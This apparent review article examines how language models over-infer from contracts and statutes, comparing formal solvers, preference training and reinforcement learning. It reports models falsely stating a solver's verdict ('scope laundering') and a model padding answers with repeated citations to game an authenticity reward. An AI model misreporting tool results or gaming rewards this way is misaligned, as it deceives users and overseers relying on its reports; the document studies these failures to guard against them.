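| Neutral items marked "entailed", as a share of all items | Guidelines | Structured | Model's verdict on formulas | Z3's verdict |
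|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.3% | 28.9% | 8.9% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.1% | 23.7% | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.4% | 20.4% | 7.4% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.9% | 26.2% | 15.4% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.4% | 42.9% | 18.8% | 11.3% |

The paper doesn't state the denominator for these errors, but they must be shares of all items, because for the two direct prompts they and the other listed errors add up to each model's total error rate. The rate among neutral items alone is therefore higher. If 59% of the items were neutral, as in the label totals, then with the guidelines prompt Claude marked about 34% of the neutral items as entailed, DeepSeek 21%, GPT-OSS 29%, Qwen 44% and Llama 52%.

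Those guidelines included an explicit warning against inferring typical business practices. In one example, a contract lets a provider terminate, but the reader should not conclude that the provider must give notice. Even with a clear definition and worked examples, the models still inferred too much.

The solver reduced over-inference in all five models, but it also missed real entailments. For DeepSeek, neutral items marked "entailed" fell from 12.1% to 1.1%, while entailed items marked "neutral" rose from 9.8% to 21.5%. A tenant who relied on such a system might conclude that her lease leaves a right unsettled when the lease guarantees it.

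Small differences in these tables deserve little weight because the paper's figures don't always agree with each other. For example, Claude's listed errors with Z3 add up to 12%, but its stated error rate is 25.5%.

### Where the formal methods failed

Some of the formulas had no basis in the contract. One clause required either party to return all materials on request, and the hypothesis was that the recipient could keep some confidential information even after returning or destroying it. The translation added axioms about permissions, duties to return information, and obligations that survive the agreement. A proof that uses such axioms may be valid, but it doesn't show what the clause entails.

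Other translations would not run. The researchers sent faulty code back to the model with the error message, up to three times. After that, 28.7% of Llama's outputs were still invalid, as were 23.6% of DeepSeek's, 15.6% of Qwen's, 6.1% of GPT-OSS's and none of Claude's. The researchers also rejected code in which the premise contradicted itself, since a contradictory premise entails everything. Invalid outputs counted as errors, which explains much of the solver method's low accuracy. Without them, DeepSeek's score would be about 59% instead of 45.3%.

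Sometimes the translation was good but the model misjudged what followed from it. In 0.7% of cases for GPT-OSS and up to 4.4% for Claude, Z3 correctly found an entailment or a contradiction that the model missed when it judged the same formulas itself.

More often, and most worryingly, a model reported "entailment" or "contradiction" as the solver's result, but Z3 returned "neutral" when the researchers ran the code. Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering". All five models did it, at rates from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen. Qwen's rate falls to 28.6% without the invalid inputs.

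Such a verdict may still be correct. Claude's own verdicts matched the new labels more often than Z3's did (83.0% against 74.5%), presumably because Claude could make up for gaps in its formulas. But a lawyer may skip her own check if she believes a solver has proved the answer. Software can prevent this by running the solver itself and showing the output, instead of asking the model to report the result.

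### Is the strict standard clear enough?

Two annotators trained in formal reasoning agreed on 81% of the labels, and a logician settled the rest. Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement, was 0.627. Most disagreements were between "entailment" and "neutral", the distinction the study was meant to measure. This disagreement would make small improvements on Claude's 83% hard to interpret.

An example in the guidelines helps explain the difficulty. The premise is "The company may disclose confidential information to affiliates," and the hypothesis is that the company may disclose confidential information. The guidelines label this neutral because the hypothesis drops the restriction to affiliates. But the hypothesis does follow if it means that the company may disclose the information to somebody, though not if it means to anybody at all. Annotators who agree about logic could therefore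 label this item differently because they read the hypothesis differently.

The paper's treatment of spoken information is also doubtful. One clause extends the parties' undertakings to all disclosed information, whatever the "way or form in which it is disclosed or recorded". Wang and colleagues mark the statement "Confidential Information may include verbally conveyed information" as neutral, because they think a reader needs an ungrounded assumption to count speech as a form of disclosure.

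That reason is unconvincing. The clause leaves the question open only if the undertakings could cover information however someone discloses it, but not when someone discloses it by speaking. That is impossible, because speaking is one way to disclose information. This follows from the meaning of the words, not from a trade custom or a rule of background law that could have been different.

A better argument for "neutral" is that the hypothesis uses "Confidential Information", which contracts normally define, whereas the clause refers simply to information. Another clause might define Confidential Information as documents with a particular stamp. But this argument conflicts with the paper's own minimal pair. Wang and colleagues label "Confidential Information may include recorded information" as entailed by the same clause, and that hypothesis needs the same link between the two terms. A definition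 could exclude recordings as easily as speech, so either both hypotheses follow from the clause or neither does.

The example also shows why a solver can return "neutral" for a statement that the text entails or contradicts. Z3 treats "spoken" and "disclosed" as unrelated symbols until someone adds an axiom stating that speaking is a way of disclosing. The same is true of "must" and "may". The guidelines rightly accept that a company that must disclose something may disclose it, but ordinary first-order logic doesn't supply that link.

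A strict reader should accept an axiom about the meaning of a word, because it fills a gap in the translation, but reject one that fills a gap in the contract, such as an axiom that employees count as Representatives. Some cases will be hard to classify, such as whether a consultant is a "business partner". The paper doesn't report how many of the 71 changes from entailment to neutral depended only on word meanings, so 71 is not a reliable count of the bridging assumptions in the original labels.

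### Asking a lawyer about the missing premise

Wang and Gilpin propose asking a lawyer about the premises that a neutral statement lacks. In logical terms, the software looks for the smallest set of axioms A that meets two conditions:

- P ∧ A ∧ ¬H is unsatisfiable, so the statement follows once the axioms are added.
- P ∧ A is satisfiable, so the axioms don't contradict the contract.

The lawyer only has to answer one narrow question, and her answer is recorded in the file. She doesn't have to list all the relevant background law in advance or recheck the whole document.

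In practice, the smallest set may be useless, because the statement itself always meets the first condition. For the ban on keeping records without agreement, the software could ask, "Should we assume that suppliers may not keep records without agreement?", which only repeats the original question. A useful system would have to find a more general premise, such as that nobody may keep customer records unless a statute permits it.

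*Know Your Limits* suggests finding the axioms with minimal correction subsets, and cites *VERGE* (Singh, Cassel and colleagues, 2026) for the technique. A minimal correction subset is a smallest set of statements to remove or revise so that an inconsistent collection becomes consistent. *VERGE* uses it to identify the fewest claims in a model's answer that need revision. Finding premises to add is a different task, because a solver can only choose among candidates that someone has written down. If a language model writes the candidates, it may leave out the premise that is needed.

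Wang and Gilpin also suggest that a small, simple set of missing axioms could justify an automatic answer, while a large or complex one would indicate real difficulty. *Marks and Spencer* shows that the number of missing premises is a poor guide to whether a court would accept them. The tenant needed only one simple premise, that a landlord must refund rent for the period after the lease ends, and the UK Supreme Court rejected it.

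Neither paper tests the proposal with lawyers. The closest working system is *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025), which checks a model's written reasoning by translating each step into logic and using Z3 to test whether it follows from what came before. If a step doesn't follow, a language model looks for a missing premise in the source or in common sense.

In one example, the system gets from "Charlie was born in 2005" to "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023" by adding the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. It would reject the claim that Charlie is at most 15, because that doesn't follow.

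Feng and colleagues tested the method on tax-law questions from SARA, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet writing both the reasoning and the translations. Claude answered 80% of the questions correctly. But only 0.6% of its chains of reasoning passed when the system could not add premises, and 15.2% passed when it could. Of the chains that passed with added premises, 87% had the right answer.

Some failures came from poor translation, but the most common problem was a step that the system could not support. Even correct legal answers therefore relied on much that the model had not stated. A second model rated 84% of the added common-sense premises acceptable and 77% necessary, so nearly a quarter were premises that a lawyer would not have needed to consider.

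### Tax law, where answers can be checked

Translation into logic has a longer record in tax law, where errors often show up as wrong numbers. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) tested models on the 100 SARA cases about how much tax someone owes. The models either calculated the answer directly or translated the statutes and facts into Prolog. The system gave no answer if the program failed or took longer than ten seconds.

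| Model and method | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, direct | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| o3, its own Prolog | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| GPT-5, direct | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| GPT-5, its own Prolog | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| GPT-5, statutes translated by people | 86 | 9 | 5 |

With Prolog, both models gave fewer wrong answers, but GPT-5 also gave many fewer right ones. The best results in the table came when people had already translated the statutes into Prolog and the model had five similar cases to imitate. Jurayj and colleagues also estimated each system's cost per return, counting penalties for errors and, for each refusal, the $270 that the average American spends on filing. For GPT-5, the cost was about $299 with direct answers, $123 with its own Prolog and $16 with the human translation.

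A refusal here means that the program didn't run. It isn't evidence about whether the law settles the question, so reporting it to a taxpayer as a gap in the law would be a mistake. SARA also uses statutes edited to remove ambiguity, so its cases rarely need the kind of premise that made the contract labels hard to agree on.

Newer results suggest that solvers help most with calculation. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, had 12 models translate only the facts and combined these translations with a human translation of the statutes. On entailment questions that needed no arithmetic, such as whether someone counts as a dependent, all 12 models did better when they answered directly. GPT-5 scored 90% directly and 81% with Prolog. The difficult part is probably matching the wording of the facts to that of the statute, which has to happen during translation,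 before the solver starts.

Solvers did better than direct answering when the researchers changed the numbers in the statutes and cases. On yes/no questions that needed arithmetic, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 98% to 73% when it answered directly but stayed at 95% with Prolog. Memorization may explain part of the fall, since SARA has been public since 2020. The new questions may also have been harder, because their wrong amounts were within about 5% of the right ones.

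The strongest models can now translate very large sets of tax rules into code. In *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, October 2026), models turned US tax forms and their instructions into programs, the largest more than 10,000 lines long. The system compared every box on the form with worked returns and rewrote the code for any box that was wrong. It was then tested on separate returns that accountants had prepared.

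GPT-6 got 66% of returns completely right when it worked them out directly with web search. The program it wrote got 95% right at the first attempt and 100% after repair. Claude Opus 5.5 got 64% right with direct answers, 52.5% with its first program, and 85% after the same kind of repair. Ordinary debugging, where the model revised the program using feedback from running it, raised Claude's score further, to 95%.

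*A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (2020), which introduced SARA, called automatic translation an open question and warned that small mistakes could cause total failure. GPT-6 has since largely solved the translation problem for tax forms. But the repair depends on having a correct value for every box, which an accountant can work out. Nobody has a similar set of answers for whether each of a thousand contracts lets customers withdraw their consent.

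### Translating the formula back

When no worked answers exist, software can check a translation with a round trip. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) had a model translate a legal rule into logic, turn the formula back into English and translate that English into logic again. The solver Z3 then checked whether the two formulas were equivalent. If they weren't, a model identified the step that had probably gone wrong and tried to repair it.

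Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 were tested on 150 Texas traffic rules and 77 rules on hunting, fishing and wildlife. Before repair, the two formulas matched for between 45% and 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the subject. Repair raised this to between 79% and 86%. When Claude diagnosed GPT-5.2's errors, the match rate reached 91% for traffic and 95% for wildlife.

A match is useful evidence that a formula is faithful, but not proof. One author compared 25 formulas with the original rules without knowing which had passed. Thirteen of the 14 that had passed were faithful, and the other had a minor error. Eight of the 11 that had failed were also faithful, so a failed round trip may mean only that the model made a mistake on the way back.

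Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the check can't detect an error that appears in both formulas. Over-inference can easily produce such an error. If a model translates the supplier's "if" as "if and only if", the English version will state that suppliers need agreement to keep records. The second translation will correctly reproduce that requirement, so the formulas will match and the invented rule will pass the check.

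Comparing the new English sentence with the original would expose the error, but this means judging entailment between two sentences, which is the original problem. The researchers made this comparison with BART, a small older model trained on MultiNLI, a dataset whose annotators could rely on world knowledge. BART flagged about 16% of the rules whose formulas matched. Some of these may be false alarms, since BART can misjudge legal text.

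Exceptions also caused trouble. Some of the 26 rules that no repair method fixed suspend a duty under certain conditions. The model restated the exception as a positive rule, and the second formula then reversed its meaning. The system also translated each rule separately, so it would miss an exception in another section, such as a ban on keeping health records. Round trips have weaknesses in mathematics too, even though a statement is easier to isolate there. *claimcheck* (2026) reports a comparison in which a round-trip check had an F1 score of 0.65 and a rival method scored 0.85.

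### Literal words and added premises

A model can read "some" literally and still add bridging assumptions. Suppose a contract says that "the recipient may share some of the Confidential Information with its Representatives". A model may correctly decide that this doesn't entail a duty to withhold the rest. The same model may then tell an employee that she can see the file because it assumes that employees are Representatives.

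To avoid the first mistake, the model has to know that "some" is compatible with "all". The word "some" appears in the text, and many textbooks explain the point. To avoid the second, the model has to notice that a definition is missing, with no particular word to signal the gap. This is difficult because the definition it has in mind is probably the usual one in other contracts, so its answer seems complete.

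Claude Sonnet 4.6 is one of the few models with evidence on both points. In Kou and colleagues' three-way test, reasoning made its readings of "some" and "or" more literal. In *Know Your Limits*, the same model marked about a third of neutral contract items as entailed when it followed the guidelines. The two studies used different texts and prompts, so they don't show that Claude made both judgments about the same sentence. *Know Your Limits* also doesn't separate implicatures from bridging assumptions, so some of Claude's errors may have involved implicatures.

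Asking for more reasoning may not help with missing premises. When a structured prompt led Claude through the analysis in stages, the share of all items that it wrongly marked as entailed rose from 20.3% to 28.9%. A premise can enter unnoticed at each added step, and unsupported steps were the most common fault in *VeriCoT*. A developer who wants to know whether a model over-infers from contracts therefore has to test it on missing definitions and background rules, because tests of "some" and "all" don't cover them.

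## Which training methods keep a model within what the text supports?

A developer whose model fails such tests can train it further. The simplest method, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate good answers. But changing "may" to "must" turns the good answer "The supplier may keep the records for two years if the customer agrees in writing" into a bad one, and imitating the good answer does little to make the bad one less likely. Preference training uses both answers and trains the model to favor the good one.

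### Training on pairs of answers

Each item in preference training contains a prompt x (a question and the legal text), a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. A widely used version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), adjusts the model to reduce this loss:

L = −E[log σ(βΔ)]

Δ = log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))

- π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to answer y. π₀(y|x) is the probability that a frozen copy, saved before training, gives to the same answer.
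- The logarithm with y⁺ measures how much more likely the preferred answer has become since training began, and the one with y⁻ does the same for the rejected answer. Δ is the difference.
- σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as σ(βΔ) approaches 1.
- β controls how far the model moves from the frozen copy. With a large β, a small change is enough to satisfy the loss.
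- E is the average over all the pairs.

Before training, the model and its copy are identical, so Δ is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves the probability of the rejected one, Δ rises to log 4, or about 1.39. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.63.

The formula doesn't refer to law or evidence, so the model learns whatever separates the preferred answers from the rejected ones. That difference might be how well the text supports the answer, but it could also be the answer's length.

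### Turning legal questions into pairs

Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, made such pairs to train reward models, which score other models' answers. They made the pairs from 100 questions that experts had written about a guide to criminal trials in Victoria, Australia.

Each question had six sets of ten passages. Three sets contained the passage with the answer and nine distractors. The other three contained only distractors, none from the same part of the guide as the answer. Four models answered each question from each of its six sets, and GPT-OSS-120B labelled the 2,400 responses.

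The labels decided which of two responses to the same question and passages was better. If the passages contained the answer, an attempt beat a refusal. Between two attempts, the better supported one won, and if they were equally well supported, correctness and then completeness decided. If the passages did not contain the answer, a refusal beat any attempt. After discarding ties, the researchers had 1,220 pairs, which they named LegalRewardBench. (An unrelated benchmark, *LegalRewardBench* (2026), has the same name and covers general legal preferences.)

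Half of the pairs (610) contrast a preferred answer with a needless refusal. Another 347 contrast a preferred refusal with an unsupported answer, and only 169 contrast two answers, with the better supported one preferred. The labels are also least certain on whether the text supports an answer. Four AI judges agreed almost perfectly on whether a response attempted an answer, but their chance-corrected agreement on support was only 0.379, where 1 is perfect.

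One preference pair shows how hard it is to define a supported answer. The question is whether a judge must excuse a juror who knows the accused, and the passage provides that the court "may" excuse someone who can't be impartial. The preferred response begins "No" and correctly explains that the passage doesn't require the court to do so. But another provision could impose that duty, so the strict answer is that this passage doesn't settle the question. The preferred response was more useful than the rejected one, a flat refusal, but the pair still rewards a model for treating the lack of a stated duty as proof that there is none.

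In their original responses, the models over-inferred more often when the distractors were on a similar topic. They correctly declined 95% of the time when the distractors were random, but only about 74% of the time when a search program had picked similar passages.

### Why the length of the answers matters

The refusals averaged 11 or 12 tokens, while the answers they were paired with averaged roughly 100. DPO adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in a response. Each one is negative, so a short refusal tends to score higher than a long answer, whatever the passages contain.

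To reduce this effect, Franzone and colleagues had Ministral-8B rewrite the short responses. It turned correct refusals into two or three sentences about what was missing, and needless refusals into confident answers from general knowledge that ignored the passages. They tested two models on 280 rewritten pairs, scoring each answer by its average log-probability per token. The table shows how often each model scored the preferred answer higher.

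| Training data | Gemma 2-2B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8% | 59.3% |
| General pairs, not about law | 66.4% | 67.6% |
| Original legal pairs | 63.6% | 61.9% |
| General and original legal pairs | 65.7% | 66.0% |
| Rewritten legal pairs | 81.1% | 81.8% |
| General and rewritten legal pairs | 81.4% | 84.9% |

Ministral-8B's best result is 25.6 points above its starting score. But besides changing the length of answers, the rewriting replaced needless refusals with invented answers, so those pairs now train a model to keep to what the text supports instead of training it when to answer. That is closer to what a legal developer needs. However, Ministral-8B rewrote both the training and the test pairs and so produced many of the rejected answers, which means the trained models may partly have learned to recognise its style.

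The general pairs are a useful check because nobody rewrote them. On a held-out set of these pairs, the best Ministral-8B model improved from 56.8% to 72.7%, but the gains were very uneven. Each row below is based on 50 pairs or fewer.

| What separates the two answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Declining when the evidence is missing | 30.0% | 78.0% |
| Answering when the evidence is there | 74.4% | 93.0% |
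| Support, in answers to questions | 74.0% | 80.0% |
| Support, in summaries | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| Completeness, in answers to questions | 28.0% | 50.0% |
| Completeness, in summaries | 38.3% | 44.7% |

The model learned when to decline but got no better at telling a faithful summary from an unfaithful one. It also remained at or below chance on completeness. Franzone and colleagues read 40 of its errors and found that in 55% of them the model preferred a shorter answer that left out exceptions, qualifications or other points. A developer who used this model to train a summariser could end up rewarding summaries that leave out exceptions.

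DPO raised Ministral-8B's accuracy on 156 of the rewritten legal pairs from 56.4% to 91.7%, while supervised fine-tuning on the same data raised it only to 58.3%. The test favours DPO, though, because it measures the gap between two answers' scores, and DPO trains the model to widen that gap.

### Testing the trained model on American law

Training also raised Ministral-8B's accuracy from 54.2% to 70.4% on Housing Statute QA, a set of 500 yes/no questions about US state housing statutes. The training had included no housing law.

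Before training, the model had scored "yes" higher almost every time. It was right on every question where the answer was yes and on 0.3% of those where it was no. Afterwards it was right on 60.7% and 74.2% respectively. So the training largely removed a habit of saying yes. A tenant is better off if a model no longer confirms every right she asks about, but this one now also denies about two in five of the statements that the statute supports. (These figures imply an overall accuracy of about 67%, so the true gain may be nearer 13 points.)

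Other results were weaker. The same model improved from 56.4% to 60.7% on 117 bar exam questions, a difference of five questions. Two Qwen3.5 models gained only 2 to 3 points on the housing questions.

All these tests measure which of two ready-made answers a model prefers. Franzone and colleagues did not test whether the trained models write better-supported answers themselves, or whether using them as reward models improves another model.

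### Pairs that differ in one detail

*Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) trains on minimal pairs, in which the rejected answer is a copy of the preferred one with a single detail changed. Two ordinary answers differ in many ways, which makes it harder for the model to learn which difference mattered.

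The researchers collected 172 Chinese, American and European regulatory documents, though they had to reconstruct some of the Chinese ones from published outlines. They added 150 invented documents. Experts recorded the details of each requirement in the real documents, and a program then altered one detail at a time to produce 13,000 pairs.

| Detail | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
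| Limit | At most 70 MPa | At most 75 MPa |
| Unit | 70 MPa | 70 bar |
| Scope | Stationary storage | All storage systems |
| Strength | Operators shall hold a certificate | Operators should hold a certificate |
| Condition | When pressure exceeds 50 MPa | Condition left out |

The two answers are identical up to the changed word, so everything before it cancels out of the DPO update. The words after it are also the same, but they still have some effect because they follow different text. Liu and colleagues prove that the changed word dominates the update if those later effects are small enough. If 200 words follow it, each must have less than about a two-hundredth of the changed word's effect.

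When used to train three Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B, the method reportedly reduced the share of wrong details by 42% to 61% relative to other methods. If another method left 20 of every 100 details wrong, this one would leave about 8 to 12 wrong. The improvement covered all five kinds of error and carried over to financial and medical documents.

This is the most direct training evidence on errors in legal summaries, since it covers widened scope, dropped conditions and changed verbs in real regulations. However, the examples of changed verbs all weaken a duty, from "shall" to "should" or "must" to "may". A model trained only on such pairs could learn to prefer "must" regardless of the text's wording, which would make overstatement worse. A developer should include just as many pairs in which the text has "may" and the rejected answer has "must".

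The scoring also accepts a condition if its words overlap closely enough with those of the correct condition, so a ten-word condition that lost its "not" would score about 0.95 out of 1 and pass without a manual check.

Automatically altered answers may also be too easy to spot. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) describes preference pairs made by corrupting citations from a database of Ukrainian court decisions. According to the paper, the true citations are easier to tell from the corrupted ones than its accuracy figure suggests.

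A more basic limitation is that these pairs change the answer but keep the regulation fixed, so a model might do well by learning which requirements are usual, without reading the document. A developer could prevent this by adding a second copy of each pair with the rule altered to reverse the preference, for example by changing "if" to "only if" in the supplier's rule. Wang and Gilpin alter the hypothesis in their minimal pairs, and have not reported training a model on them.

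### Using a formal checker as the reward

Preference training needs someone to prepare the pairs. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and receives a score for each. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), works in four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt.
2. A program or another model gives each answer i a reward rᵢ.
3. The software compares each reward with the rest of the group by calculating Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s, where m is the group's average reward and s is its standard deviation.
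4. Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely, with limits on how far the model can move at once.

If four answers earn 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, their A values are about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If all four earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group.

The reward often comes from another language model. For *Unilaw-R1*, Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Chinese legal exam questions and had an AI judge score the "legal validity" of its reasoning. But a correct final answer earned 0.9, while the judge could add at most 0.2, so the training mostly rewarded correct answers, which a model can reach from an unsupported premise.

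Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, propose a formal checker. Their model would translate statutes into an extended version of Catala, a programming language for rules with exceptions. A translation would earn full credit if it was well formed and passed a set of tests based on legal commentary and worked examples, partial credit if it was well formed but failed the tests, and no credit if it was not well formed. This is only a design, and they acknowledge that they have not yet tested it against other systems.

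Heydari and Leowald argue that a model can't game such a reward, because the checker approves only results it can certify. But a translation that turned the supplier's "if" into "only if" would be well formed, and it would pass unless a test included a customer who had not agreed. They concede that the translation may encode the wrong rule. Their design also translates the rule back into English, but this step can miss the same error.

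When no rule applies to a case, a Catala program returns an "empty" result, which Heydari and Leowald interpret as a gap in the statute. The result could equally mean that the translator left out a section.

Wang and Gilpin propose rewarding a model when a solver confirms that its claims follow from the source, instead of relying on ratings from people or AI judges, but they have not reported any training results. A model that writes its own formulas could earn this reward by adding whatever premise it needs. The models in *Know Your Limits* did this even without a reward for it. To prevent this, someone would have to translate the contract into formulas in advance and stop the model from changing them.

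Logic benchmarks avoid this problem because they supply the premises as formulas. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) used a solver to check whether each step of a model's reasoning followed from only the premises and the steps already accepted. A well-formed step that didn't follow scored 0.1. A step that followed but misapplied its stated rule, or made no real progress, scored 0.3, and a fully valid step scored 1.

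Their illustration resembles the no-consent ban. In it, an ordinary model concludes that Alex has no access because Alex is not a manager, although people who aren't managers may also have access. The solver would reject that step, so the training discourages a model from reading "if" as "only if". Zhang and colleagues report higher accuracy for four models on three logic benchmarks. But they define the task so that one of the possible answers always follows from the premises, so the model gets no practice in recognising when none does.

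### Why a failed proof does not show that the text is silent

A checker can confirm a proof that a text entails a statement, or a proof that it entails the statement's denial. If a model finds neither proof, the text may leave the question open, or the model may be bad at finding proofs.

Suppose a model tries to prove that suppliers may keep records without agreement, then that they may not, and fails both times. "Unknown" is the right answer. If the model also fails to prove either the one-year statement or its negation, the checker's output is the same, but "unknown" is wrong because the rule entails the statement.

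*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method designed for this problem. The model argues for the statement, for its denial and for "unknown", meaning that neither follows, and then chooses a final answer. Lean 4, a program that checks proofs, can accept or reject the proofs of the statement and its denial. The case for "unknown" has no proof, and it earns no verification reward when the other two proofs fail. It earns credit only for matching the official label and for matching the model's final answer.

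The formal checker does not verify "unknown" answers, which matter most for over-inference, so the model learns them from labels, as it would in ordinary training. Chen and colleagues kept a "true" or "false" training item only if Lean accepted a proof, but an "unknown" item needed only a valid translation. Where a dataset had no "unknown" label, they used a stronger model to help decide which items should have one.

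A solver such as Z3 can prove that a translated rule leaves a statement open by finding two situations where the rule holds, one where the statement is true and one where it is false. This is better evidence than a failed attempt to prove the statement, and a developer could reward a model for producing such situations. But Z3 can't always find them for complicated texts, and a translation that omits a clause can make a contract seem to leave open a point that it settles.

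Chen and colleagues tested their method on six general reasoning benchmarks, each with the answers "true", "false" and "unknown". These are the averages:

| Model | Before training | Best rival method | VeriLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.0% | 94.7% | 96.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.7% | 84.1% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.5% | 62.4% | 67.4% |

The averages can hide large differences because accuracy on "unknown" isn't reported separately. If "unknown" was the correct answer to a third of the questions, Qwen3-8B must have got roughly 90% or more of those right, while Llama could have got almost all of them wrong. Also, one of the benchmarks is a version of SNLI, where the wording of a hypothesis often reveals that it is neutral.

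Much of Qwen3-8B's improvement came from giving it formal translations of the questions, which raised its average from 80.7% to 90.0%. Ordinary GRPO then brought it to 92.7%, but training with random rewards reached 91.9%, so much of that gain didn't depend on accurate rewards. Separate rewards for the three cases raised the average to 93.7%, and letting the model repair failed proofs during the test accounted for the rest of the improvement.

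### Rewarding real citations

Checking whether a statute exists is much easier than checking whether it supports a claim, so rewarding a model for citing real statutes is attractive. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found that a model could raise this reward without getting better at law.

Researchers started with a Qwen3-8B model that they had already trained on Chinese court cases. The reward was the share of statute citations in the model's reasoning that were authentic. A citation counted as authentic if its name, number and quoted text matched a real provision.

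An answer with two authentic citations and two faulty ones scores 0.5. If it includes each authentic citation five times, it scores 10 out of 12, or 0.83. Training with GRPO led the model to repeat citations in this way, an example of reward hacking.

| Training | Authenticity reward | Score for applying the right law | Citations per answer | Mentions of each correct, relevant statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
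| Before reinforcement learning | 0.542 | 0.667 | 3.18 | 1.21 |
| GRPO | 0.934 | 0.669 | 12.46 | 4.87 |
| LABPO | 0.761 | 0.681 | 4.27 | 1.48 |

Padding explains only part of the rise in the reward. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that faulty citations fell from about 1.5 per answer to about 0.8. But the model hardly improved at applying the right law, and its answers became much harder to read.

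Hu and colleagues' remedy, LABPO, uses such rewards only while they help. It regularly tests the model on separate legal questions. If the model's best score hasn't improved by a set amount over several tests (four in the main experiment), LABPO turns the reward off and restores the best-scoring earlier version of the model. It can then switch to another reward. Rewards for the final task stay on throughout.

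LABPO kept repetition low and gave the best legal score, although it improved on the starting model by only 0.014. It doesn't repair the reward. Counting each statute once would stop the repetition, but a model could still pad its answer with real but irrelevant statutes. Hu and colleagues have another reward for whether the cited statutes support the conclusion, but it relies on an AI judge. LABPO also depends on the official answers to the separate test questions. If those answers treat unsupported inferences as correct, LABPO will keep a reward that encourages them.

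### What has been tested on legal text

The formal methods have the clearest definition of support but the least evidence from law.

| Study | Material | Can "the text leaves it open" be right? |
|---|---|---|
| Franzone and colleagues | Australian criminal law, US housing statutes and bar questions | Yes, in the Australian tests with the key passage removed |
| Liu and colleagues | Regulations and invented documents | No, a case is compliant or non-compliant |
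| Cai and colleagues | Chinese legal exam questions | No |
| Hu and colleagues | Chinese cases and three LegalBench tasks | No |
| Heydari and Leowald | None, design only | Yes, as an "empty" result |
| Wang and Gilpin | None for training | Yes, in the proposal |
| Zhang and colleagues | General logic problems | No |
| Chen and colleagues | General reasoning problems | Yes, but without a proof |

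*Sequent-Prover* (2026) trains models to write problems for Z3 and repair their mistakes, but it also covers general formal reasoning rather than law. Logic problems supply all their premises, so success on them may not carry over to contracts, where the reader has to notice when a definition is missing.

Even the legal tests with an "open" answer cover only part of the problem. When Franzone and colleagues removed the key passage, they also removed everything else from the same part of the guide, so the model never received the neighbouring rules most likely to lead it to infer an answer. It also learned to report that a search had failed, which is different from reading a whole contract and concluding that it does not address the question.

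Nayakanti and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on contracts that are silent on a point. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on ContractNLI's labels, which made it much better at recognising what a contract doesn't mention. But those labels accept some bridging assumptions, so the same training can also teach a model to make inferences that a strict reader would reject.

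## Can a model be trained to say how sure it is, or to decline?

Training on such labels still leaves some wrong answers, and they look just like the right ones. If the model attached a figure to each claim, such as "80% sure", a reader could use it to decide which claims to check, but only if the reader knew what the model was 80% sure of.

### Three meanings of "80% sure"

Suppose a model is 80% sure that, without written agreement, a supplier may not keep customer records. This could be the probability that:

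- the rule entails the ban;
- a lawyer would accept the ban as a reading of the rule;
- a court would enforce the ban.

A model's confidence that a text entails a reading can be very different from its confidence that lawyers would accept the reading or that a court would adopt it. In early 2024, lawyers disputed whether a single three-point offence disqualified a defendant from the safety valve. The statutory paragraph didn't entail that it did, so the figure for entailment should have been close to zero. The federal appeals courts were split, so the figure for lawyers should have been somewhere in the middle. After the Supreme Court decided *Pulsifer* in March, the figure for a court should have risen to nearly 100%, but the figure for entailment should not have moved, because the wording hadn't changed.

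In training, a developer compares the model's stated confidence in a claim with a label that marks the claim as right or wrong. If half the labels record whether the text entails the claim and the other half record whether courts accepted it, the model will learn to give about 50% to a claim on which the two kinds of label disagree. That figure is wrong as an estimate of either entailment or the court's decision. The developer therefore has to choose one target, label every item for that target and tell users what the figure means.

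A model also needs a way to report that the text does not settle a question. If it assigns 50% to "The customer can withdraw the agreement", a reader cannot tell whether the rule leaves the question open or the model is unable to work out what the rule provides. If the model can also answer "the rule leaves this open", it can assign 95% to that answer.

### Why models guess

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while declining earns none. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves that declining is never the best choice under this scoring. The paper also reviews ten popular benchmarks and finds that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Reinforcement learning that rewards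 only correct answers creates the same incentive to guess.

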